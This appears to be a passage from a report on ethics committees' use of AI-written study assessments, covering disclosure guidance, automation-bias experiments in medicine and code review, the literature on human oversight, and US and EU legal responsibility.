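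The European Commission asks researchers who use generative AI substantially to disclose the tool, and suggests giving its name, version and date and explaining how it affected the work. Researchers should also disclose or discuss the tool's limitations and any steps they took to reduce them, and share prompts and outputs where relevant. These requirements also make sense for an ethics assessment. But as *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) points out, the Commission's guidelines address researchers, research organisations and funders, and leave out ethics committees.

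The guidelines also advise researchers not to use generative AI substantially in sensitive activities that could affect other researchers, such as peer review and the evaluation of research proposals. Even using a model to help understand the main elements of a paper counts as substantial. The guidelines are not binding and don't name ethics review, but the wording seems broad enough to include it. A committee that accepts this advice shouldn't request an AI-written assessment at all, however good the limitations statement is. The advice doesn't apply in the same way to researchers who ask a model to assess their own study.

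WHO's July 2026 guidance has a chapter on using AI for ethics review. Besides the problem of local context, it lists risks such as hallucination, over-reliance and breaches of confidentiality. Elsewhere in the guidance, WHO asks researchers to disclose the AI tools they used, how well the tools perform and how they applied them, including the prompts. The considerations for ethics committees don't include a matching duty to disclose their own use of AI.

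Other recent guidance deals mainly with AI in studies or in applications. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC, 2025) has published questions to help researchers and committees think through research that involves AI. The *Guideline on the Use and Disclosure of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Osler Research Ethics Board at a Canadian hospital, covers the disclosure and review of AI-generated content in applications. The University of Queensland's *Guide for AI use in UQ Ethics Applications* (2026) advises researchers to use AI to assist their own judgement, because applications require understanding of context, culture and participants' welfare. A committee that wants rules for AI-written assessments could adapt some of this material, but Advarra notes that guidance on AI within the oversight process itself is still limited.

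### Putting each warning beside its finding

Suppose the assessment of the mood study opens with a typical disclaimer: "AI generated this assessment. It may contain errors and does not replace committee review." The reviewer reads that the study has suitable procedures for pupils in distress. She knows the assessment could be wrong, but the protocol does mention a procedure, so the claim seems correct and she moves on.

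A specific note beside the same sentence would give her a reason to stop. The table gives examples of such notes for three findings and one omission.

| What the assessment contains | Note beside it | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| "The study has suitable procedures for pupils in distress." | The model did not receive the procedure, only a sentence that mentions it. | Asks for the procedure and checks who reads diary entries, and when |
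| "Pupils aged 16 and over do not need a parent's permission." | The assessment cites no rule. Nobody has checked this against current law or the schools' policies. | Asks the ethics office and the schools before advising the researchers |
| "Pupils may feel pressure to join because their teachers will recruit them." | This appeared in two of five runs. The protocol confirms that teachers will hand out the forms. | Asks whether someone else could recruit the pupils |
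| Nothing about the app company's access to diary entries | The prompt did not cover this, and the model did not receive the company's privacy policy. | Reads the policy and asks the company who can see the entries |

When the reviewer obtains the distress procedure, she learns that the researchers will read diary entries only on weekdays, a problem the general disclaimer gave her no reason to look for. A pupil who wrote on Friday evening about wanting to hurt himself would get no response until Monday. The committee can now require weekend cover, or ask the team to remove the diary and tell pupils where to find urgent help.

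The note about parental permission would stop her from passing on a legal claim that may be false. The note about teachers would support a valid concern that she might have dismissed because most of the runs left it out. A limitations statement can therefore make readers more willing to act on a finding as well as more cautious.

Omissions, in the last row, have no finding to attach a note to, so they need a separate short list. The best place for it is the top of the assessment, with the missing documents, because a reader who stops early would miss a list at the end.

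### Will anyone read it?

Busy people often skip long statements, and a committee may soon stop noticing a page of limitations attached to every assessment. This is a good reason not to include every possible warning in every report, since readers could easily miss important gaps among minor ones.

Much of the information doesn't need to appear each time. Facts about the tool, such as its version, test results and usual output length, can go in a separate document, which members read when they start using the tool and again when it changes. The assessment itself needs only the gaps that matter for the study under review. For the mood study, the statement at the top could read:

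"The model received the protocol and the pupil information sheet, but not the letter to parents or the distress procedure. It had no information about the schools. The prompt did not cover the app company's access to diary entries. The developer has not tested this tool on studies in schools. Before the meeting, reviewers should read the two missing documents and ask the company who can read the entries."

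This is 67 words long, while EthicAlly's standard disclaimer is 75. The notes beside the findings add text, but readers see each one when they need it. A specific statement also changes from one study to the next, so members have more reason to read it than a paragraph they already know.

Notes beside only some findings could still mislead readers about the rest, as uncertainty marks can, so the tool should give every finding a brief status, such as "checked by staff" or "not checked". If almost all the findings are unchecked, one sentence saying so at the top would be clearer than repeating the label 20 times.

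The wording should give readers a specific task instead of making them distrust the whole assessment. A reviewer who sees "Ask who reads diary entries at weekends" knows how to settle a doubt, whereas one who sees "this section may be unreliable" could ignore a real danger. Whether committees would respond this way is unknown. Researchers could test it by giving several committees the same assessment with either a general disclaimer or specific notes, then counting how many members ask for the missing documents and how many valid concerns each committee discards.

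Some limitations are easier to remove than to explain. If a protocol mentions a distress procedure that the user hasn't uploaded, the software can request it before the model writes anything. If the user doesn't have the document, the software can leave out any verdict on the procedure and request the document from the researchers.

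## Does a human check catch the errors in an AI-written assessment?

The usual safeguard against a faulty AI-written assessment is a person who reads it and then decides. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Grohmann and the University of Queensland all rely on this. Experiments in which people read scans, answered medical questions or reviewed code suggest that a human check catches some errors, misses many, and may do little to find problems the AI didn't raise. No published experiment appears to have tested ethics committees in this way.

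### Wrong claims and missing concerns

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a committee member to accept a false claim, such as a reference to a rule that doesn't exist, or to overlook a problem because the assessment didn't mention it.

In ethics review, the concerns an assessment misses matter more than the false claims it makes. A committee member can check a false claim against the protocol, but to find a missing concern she has to read the protocol as if the assessment didn't exist, which takes most of the time the tool was supposed to save. If nobody does this, the study may start without anyone having addressed the danger.

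*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, similarly says that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. It also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who checks such a note was at the appointment and may remember what the patient said, whereas a committee member has no memory of the study to draw on because it hasn't happened yet.

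### When the machine raises no concern

An AI result of "normal" for a scan that shows disease is the closest equivalent in medical imaging to an ethics assessment that misses a concern. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked radiologists whether each of 90 chest x-rays called for a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the x-rays unaided, then read them again in three later sessions with results they believed came from an AI. The researchers had chosen these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

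Four of the wrong results labelled a cancer as normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when they worked alone, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when they saw the AI result. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each figure is based on about 20 readings and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. An earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, found a similar effect. When software failed to flag a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of the readers who used it reported cancer, compared with 46% of those who worked without it.

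Keeping the AI result on file may add to the pressure to agree. In the x-ray experiment, radiologists accepted 86.0% of the false alarms when they believed the patient's record would include the AI result, and 80.5% when they believed the researchers would delete it. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that people prefer not to disagree with the AI on record. Ethics committees keep records too, and a member may hesitate to contradict an assessment that an auditor could read later.

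An ethics assessment that misses a problem doesn't mention it, whereas a result of "normal" is an explicit statement. The closest test of such omissions comes from software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and others from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

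| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Planted faults found (median) | Different lines of code discussed, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete list of planted faults | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started from these reviews found very few of the others. They focused mostly on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. They kept 89% of its points, which made their reviews longer, but two independent developers rated GPT-4's extra points as less serious than the planted faults. Starting from the AI reviews didn't save the developers time or make them more confident.

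A better model would have found more of the faults, and the last row of the table suggests that people would have kept them. But the experiment gives little reason to expect human readers to add the faults that a partial list leaves out. A committee that starts from an AI-written assessment could write longer comments than before and still miss the same serious dangers. The comparison used 24 reviews for each starting point, and code is easier to test than a protocol, so the size of the effect in ethics review is unknown.

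Human checks may miss errors partly because of how attention works. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment, conducted without AI, in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to see it because they were looking for nodules. A committee member who has just read a list of eight concerns may similarly miss other problems in the protocol because she is checking for those eight.

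### How often professionals accept wrong advice

Wrong advice can badly mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

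Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both without AI and with the false mark.

Teaching people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got the advice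 unchanged, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Since the other three cases had no planted errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably larger than 14 points.

A reader can also see the facts correctly and still follow a wrong recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees changed their management decision to follow it in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. An ethics committee member could similarly recognise that patients may feel pressure to join a study but accept an AI-written assessment's conclusion that the recruitment plan is fine.

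Many of these experiments make the AI wrong far more often than a good tool would be, so they measure how people respond to errors rather than how much harm a tool would do in practice. A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used a system that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists were less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 readings (0.6%), and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

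Even accurate advice can do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. This is a concern for English committees, which have about 40 minutes per study.

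People don't always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers responded to first opinions from an AI and from a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers used.

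### Convincing explanations and citations

An AI-written assessment gives reasons and often cites guidelines, which should make it easier to check, but the reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

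Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so the AI helped overall. But their response to the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Before the doctor saw the advice | What the doctor then did | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | Switched to the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
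| Doctor right, AI wrong | Kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The last row is worrying because doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so a doctor whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more kindly. Even so, these doctors were specifically told to judge the sources separately from the answer, which is more careful than how most people read. A committee member who finds a real regulation cited beside a wrong conclusion could easily make the same mistake.

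Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice more often with explanations than without (74.6% vs. 69.9%), but they did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% vs. 40.0%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not clearly improve accuracy.

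Explanations do sometimes help people catch an AI's errors. On LSAT questions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors when it explained its answer, and from 27.5% when they saw only the answer. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. Neither advantage helps much when an assessment describes a protocol coherently but leaves out a danger.

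The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some received no AI advice, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice, more than the other formats did.

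Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors, but it made almost no difference when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of these cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. With the ranked list, they followed the top suggestion in 80.0% of such cases. EthicAlly's reports also rank their findings, from high-priority to minor, but nobody has tested whether people follow a ranked list of ethical concerns as readily.

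### Making people think before they read

One possible remedy is to have members form their own view before they read the AI's assessment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Doctors in one group could use a version of GPT-4 from the start, while those in the other made their own diagnosis before consulting it. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

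The trial isn't good evidence for letting the AI go first in ethics review. The AI working alone had the highest average score, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. When the AI performs that well, anything that makes people rely on it more will tend to raise their scores. The trial doesn't show which order protects people when the AI is wrong.

In the AI-second group, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before looking at those answers, but transcripts suggested that its analysis still leaned towards them. A committee that uploads its draft opinion with the protocol could get the same opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

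People who decide first can still be swayed by wrong advice. The dermatology doctors recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and many then gave up correct ones. But a member who writes down her concerns before opening the assessment has a list that the assessment didn't shape, with any concerns she noticed that the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing code reviewers the automatic review only after they have submitted their own comments, though they didn't test this.

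Researchers have also tried to slow readers down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. People accepted less wrong advice under these designs, known as cognitive forcing, than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A busy ethics office might likewise drop its most useful safeguard because committee members find it annoying. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar findings and notes that people rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from checking.

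A recent trial tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful advice instead. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in half of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately, so it can't show how much each contributed.

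A traffic light could help a committee decide which claims to check first. It would be less reliable for finding omissions, because the other models might overlook the same issue. Members could then take a green light to mean that nothing was missing.

### What the peer review trial measured

The largest experiment on AI and expert reviewing was run at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI feedback had improved the quality of reviews and reviewers' engagement. His claim is based on *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), which measures quality more narrowly than the word suggests.

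The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews submitted for the 2025 conference. An hour after each chosen review was submitted, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticism, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. If the system found any, it privately suggested changes to the reviewer, who could ignore them. Almost 19,000 reviews received suggestions.

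Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being chosen for feedback added about 14 words to the average review. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions. Papers in the feedback group had a slightly higher acceptance rate (32.3%, against 30.8%), a difference that could be due to chance.

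None of these results shows whether reviewers caught more errors in the papers. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve points that reviewers had already made, not to add new ones. It also rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The trial therefore can't support a claim that people who read an AI-written assessment will find what it missed.

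It does support a more modest use of AI. The reviewers wrote their reviews before receiving any feedback, so the software couldn't influence what they initially looked for. An ethics office could use a similar tool to flag vague comments from its members. If a member wrote only that "the consent process is inadequate", the tool could prompt her to specify which part is inadequate and what the researchers should change.

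Zou told Stanford HAI that AI reviewers are strongest on inconsistencies that people can verify, such as a number that differs between a table and the text. He considers them weaker at judging a paper's novelty or significance, where their comments can border on flattery. Ethics committees need both kinds of check, but they have people meet and discuss a study because it calls for judgement.

### Does routine use weaken people's skills?

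A human check also depends on people keeping the ability to do the work themselves. The most direct evidence that using AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find these growths. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

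That is a large drop in a short time, but the study can't prove that AI caused it, because it compared two periods without a control group of centres that never introduced AI. Patients or workload may have changed between the periods. The doctors may also have made less effort on the days without AI, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study didn't follow them for long enough to show whether their performance recovered.

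There appears to be no comparable study of ethics committees, and one would be hard to carry out because a committee has no count of the ethical problems it overlooked, whereas a colonoscopy centre can count adenomas. Committee members also get much less practice than endoscopists. If new members always start from an AI-written assessment, they may never learn to read a protocol without one, and the committee would have no earlier performance to compare them with.

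### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Research suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them, because they often fail to notice an algorithm's errors and sometimes override it when it is right. Green argues that the promise of supervision also makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to use, so officials and vendors can adopt it without fixing its faults and blame the person supervising it when something goes wrong.

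Green would keep people involved in decisions, but before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would have it show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case. Under this standard, a company whose tool misses a third of serious problems would have to show that committees using the tool find those problems, not just that a committee makes the final decision.

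In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes improving oversight through institutions that don't take their competence for granted. His principles include collective decisions, transparency and holding overseers to account. He also distinguishes between people who help make a decision and people who correct a machine's decision afterwards. An ethics committee should be in the first group, but a member who only looks over a finished assessment belongs to the second.

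Another reply, based on the experiments, is that human checks are imperfect but far from useless. The dermatology doctors resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right, and the trial with traffic lights suggests that better design can improve people's performance. Green could answer that both results come from testing a particular arrangement, which is what he asks for. His argument is hardest to answer when the only evidence of oversight is a sentence saying that a human makes the final decision.

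His concern applies especially to tools that determine what people look at, such as Univo IRB's, which flags issues for discussion. If a committee discusses only those issues, its members can correct a false alarm but have no chance to notice issues the AI didn't flag.

### What carries over to ethics committees

Most of these experiments tested one person at a time on questions with a known answer. Committees discuss studies as a group, which could help them catch errors. If five members read the protocol independently and each has an even chance of noticing a particular danger, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If they all begin with the same assessment and it leads them to the same pages, that chance could rise towards 50%.

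The code reviewers showed some sign of this. Those who started from scratch differed more in which lines they commented on, while those who started from an automatic review tended to stay close to it. This variation lets a group cover more of a document than any one member does, though it can also look like inconsistency.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that groups tend to discuss information that everyone already has and often neglect what only one member knows. If the whole committee receives an AI-written assessment, its points become shared information. A concern that only one member has noticed might then get less attention, especially if she is new or finds the concern hard to put into words.

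Committees whose members lack training in ethics could also be easier to mislead. Joel Seah told Kusterbeck that doctors generally have the medical knowledge to question an AI's diagnosis, but committee members may lack the expertise to question its ethical judgement. Many committees include no research ethicist or moral philosopher. The least experienced readers in the mammogram and brain scan experiments were the easiest to mislead, which supports his concern. Committee members also rarely find out that an assessment was wrong, so they have little chance to learn when to distrust the tool.

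Much of what committee members contribute doesn't depend on training in ethics. A nurse may know that the ward named in a protocol has nobody on duty who could respond to a participant in distress. A lay member may know that people in her town would be afraid to sign a form with the police logo on it. An assessment based only on the protocol would probably contain neither fact, and a fluent argument about the principles of research ethics gives these members no reason to doubt what they know. But they may say nothing because they feel less expert than the assessment seems.

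## Who is legally responsible when a committee relies on an AI-written assessment?

A committee that adopts an AI-written assessment is as responsible for its determination as if its members had written the assessment themselves. Research rules in the United States and the European Union give the decision to people, and a disclaimer can't transfer it to a tool or its vendor. Disclaimers and contracts matter more for liability (the duty to compensate someone for harm) because they can change who pays. The largest gap in the US rules is that no provision names the person who decides on exempt studies.

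### Steps that US law reserves for people

The Common Rule doesn't mention AI, but its requirements imply that committee members are human. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each committee to keep a list of its members by name, with their degrees, relevant experience and any relationship with the institution. The committee's qualifications must come from its members, so an institution can't make up for a missing specialist by buying software. A model also couldn't count as one of the committee's non-voting outside advisers, since the rule calls them "individuals". These provisions don't stop members from reading a model's output, as they might a textbook or a staff memo.

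The table shows who must take each step and whether software could take it alone.

| Step | Who must take it | Can software take it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that a study is exempt without limited review | The rule names nobody | The rule doesn't expressly forbid it |
| Carry out the limited review that some exemptions require | The committee, its chair or an experienced member | No |
| Approve a study under expedited review | The chair or an experienced member | No |
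| Approve a study at full review | A majority of the members present | No |
| Reject a study | The committee, at a meeting | No |
| Certify approval to a federal funder | The institution | No |
| Summarise an application or draft a letter | The rule names nobody | Yes, if people make the decision in the letter |

The rule is stricter about who decides than about how they prepare. Before approving a study, the committee must determine that it meets every approval criterion. Members can satisfy that requirement if they read an AI-written assessment, discuss the study and then adopt all the assessment's points. The rule also requires them to review the research at the meeting, and they would struggle to show that they had done so if they approved ten studies in a single vote because the tool raised no concerns. Between these extremes, the rule has no test for how much reliance is too much.

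Expedited review offers less protection against careless reliance on an AI-written assessment because one person can approve a study. These studies also don't need continuing review, the periodic check of approved research, unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee must tell all its members about expedited approvals, but a member who sees a title on a list has not reviewed the study. If the reviewer accepted a faulty assessment, the committee might learn of the problem only after something went wrong.

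A committee's records may not show that it relied uncritically on an AI-written assessment. Section 46.115 of the Common Rule requires minutes to show who attended, how members voted, why they required changes or rejected a study, and how they resolved any controversial issues. It also requires an expedited reviewer to record the reason for deciding that a study on HHS's list involves more than minimal risk, but not for deciding that the risk is minimal. The section doesn't specifically require a committee to record that it used AI.

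The provision on conflicts of interest has a similar gap. It bars members with a conflicting interest in a study from taking part in its review, except to provide information the committee requests, but it doesn't cover the suppliers of their software. A committee could therefore use a tool built by a drug company to review that company's trial, and no member would have a conflict under this provision. The committee would still have to protect participants, and would be wise to treat the tool's assessment as material from the sponsor.

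The head of a federal department or agency can waive parts of the Common Rule for particular studies or types of research, provided that the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont principles and no other law requires the usual ones. The agency must normally publish a notice explaining its reasons. An agency could try to use this power to lift the restrictions on software and authorise some form of automated review, but an institution or vendor can't waive them itself.

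The main regulatory penalties under the Common Rule fall on the institution and its committee. An agency can restrict or stop a committee's use of expedited review. It can also end funding for the research or put conditions on the institution's assurance, which is its written promise to follow the rules. The rule gives agencies no similar powers over a company that only supplied the software.

Unlike software vendors, commercial committees make determinations themselves. When an institution relies on an outside committee, the two must document what each will do to comply with the rule. The institution could use that document to require the committee to disclose its AI tools. Without such a term, a university might not know that a model had been used to help assess its researchers' studies.

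### Who decides that a study is exempt?

The Common Rule describes the categories of exempt research in detail but doesn't specify who decides whether a study fits one. Its provisions for moving from the old rules to the new ones mention studies for which "a determination is made that the research is exempt", without saying who makes it. Institutions usually settle this in their own policies, for example by giving the decision to trained staff. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees these rules, has recommended that institutions not let investigators decide alone, because investigators have a conflict of interest.

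The rule therefore does not expressly prevent an institution from letting software decide whether a study is exempt, but the software's decision would have no special legal force. Exemption depends on whether everything the study does with participants falls within the listed categories. If software exempts a study that doesn't qualify, the researchers are doing regulated research without the approval they need. Department and agency heads also keep the final say on whether the Common Rule covers an activity.

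Small details can decide whether a study is exempt. Suppose researchers describe an online survey of adults about illegal drug use as anonymous, but collect email addresses for a prize draw and store them with the answers. The survey then fails the test that requires investigators to record no identities. It also fails the alternative test, because disclosure could expose participants to prosecution. It might still be exempt, but only after a committee or its expedited reviewer had checked the protections for privacy and confidentiality. An AI assessment based only on the word "anonymous" could miss these problems.

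Under HHS's rules on research with children, the exemption for surveys and interviews doesn't cover most studies of minors. If those rules applied, the invented mood-tracking study of pupils aged 15 to 17 would not qualify as an exempt survey, even if the questions were harmless. A tool that matched "survey" to the exemption without checking the pupils' ages would wrongly treat the study as exempt.

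Even a correct exemption can leave people with too little protection. SACHRP, the committee that then advised HHS on research protections, warned in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that some exemptions predate the widespread use of AI and very large datasets. Its example was studies that use social media posts, whose authors may not know that researchers are using them. A model could apply the exemption correctly without mentioning that concern unless its prompt asked for it.

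### The official exemption tool that was never adopted

US agencies' 2015 proposal to revise the Common Rule included a software tool that investigators and others could use to determine whether a study was exempt, as *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions* reports. The government would have supplied the tool, and federal agencies would have presumed its result was correct if the user entered accurate information. The institution could then have relied on that result without a further check, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour.

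Under the safe harbour, the government would have been responsible for the tool's logic and the user for the facts entered. No current disclaimer divides responsibility this way. If the logic proved wrong, an institution that had relied on the result in good faith would have had some protection from the regulator. A university that uses a commercial model today has no such protection, however accurate the model is.

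Stockdale, an ethics review professional interviewed about the proposal, feared that researchers would get an answer from a website and then "go away". He described discussing ethical principles with researchers whose studies were exempt, including what they should tell participants. These conversations could improve a study even though the law didn't require them, and a tool that answered only the legal question would have removed the opportunity for them.

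The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) acknowledges that the agencies dropped several of their 2015 proposals from the final rule. A summary by Montclair State University (2021) notes that they left out the decision tool but might develop one later. In Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*, Stockdale welcomed the change, calling the tool "a terrible idea" and predicting compliance problems, but his comments don't establish why the agencies dropped it.

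If the agencies revived the idea, an AI model would be harder to test than a fixed questionnaire. A questionnaire can be built to give the same result for the same answers, so officials can test every path through it, whereas a language model may answer differently from one run to the next or after an update. Before offering a safe harbour for a model's output, an agency would have to decide which version to cover and who would test the next one.

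### European rules on committees and automated decisions

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which covers trials of medicines, defines an ethics committee as an independent body established under a member state's law and empowered to give opinions. The committee must take account of the views of laypersons, particularly patients or patients' organisations. This definition alone wouldn't rule out a body that relied heavily on software. But Article 9 requires a reasonable number of people, who together have the necessary qualifications and experience, to assess a trial jointly. At least one of them must be a layperson.

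These assessors must also be independent of the sponsor, the trial site, the investigators and anyone financing the trial, and free of any other undue influence. The "undue influence" requirement is broader than the US provision on members' conflicts. A critic could cite it if assessors depend on software from a company with an interest in the trial, though the regulation doesn't mention such a case. For research other than medicine trials, much depends on national law and the type of study.

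Data protection law may offer another limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Having a human sign the final decision does not necessarily prevent Article 22 from applying.

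The EU Court of Justice undermined that assumption in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks scores that predicted whether people would repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan challenged the agency's handling of her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, splitting the work between two organisations could have left people without the protection of Article 22.

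That reasoning seems to fit a committee that merely endorses an AI-written assessment, with the committee as the bank and the assessment as the score. But the comparison fails because SCHUFA scored a particular person using data about her, whereas an ethics assessment normally evaluates a study. The protocol usually contains no personal data about future participants, who in most studies can still refuse to join.

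The investigator has a better argument that Article 22 applies, because an application contains the investigator's name and often a CV, and a rejection could damage a career. If software rated investigators' competence or past conduct, and the committee nearly always followed the rating, Article 22 could plausibly apply. If the software only assessed the study's risks and consent procedures, the link to the investigator's personal data would be much weaker. Article 22 therefore probably doesn't apply to most AI-written ethics assessments, even when a committee relies on them heavily.

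The GDPR's other requirements still apply if an upload contains personal data, such as an investigator's contact details or notes about a participant in an earlier study. The institution needs a lawful basis for processing those data and suitable terms with the vendor. These duties protect the people whose data the tool receives, but don't improve its ethical advice.

Ethics review may also come to carry more weight in European data protection law. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, opened a consultation on draft guidelines about research. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* explains that the draft lists six factors that indicate whether an activity counts as scientific research under the GDPR. One is adherence to ethical standards, and the draft treats ethics committee review as an important sign of it. If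 a committee approved studies without real scrutiny, its approval would be poor evidence that they met those standards.

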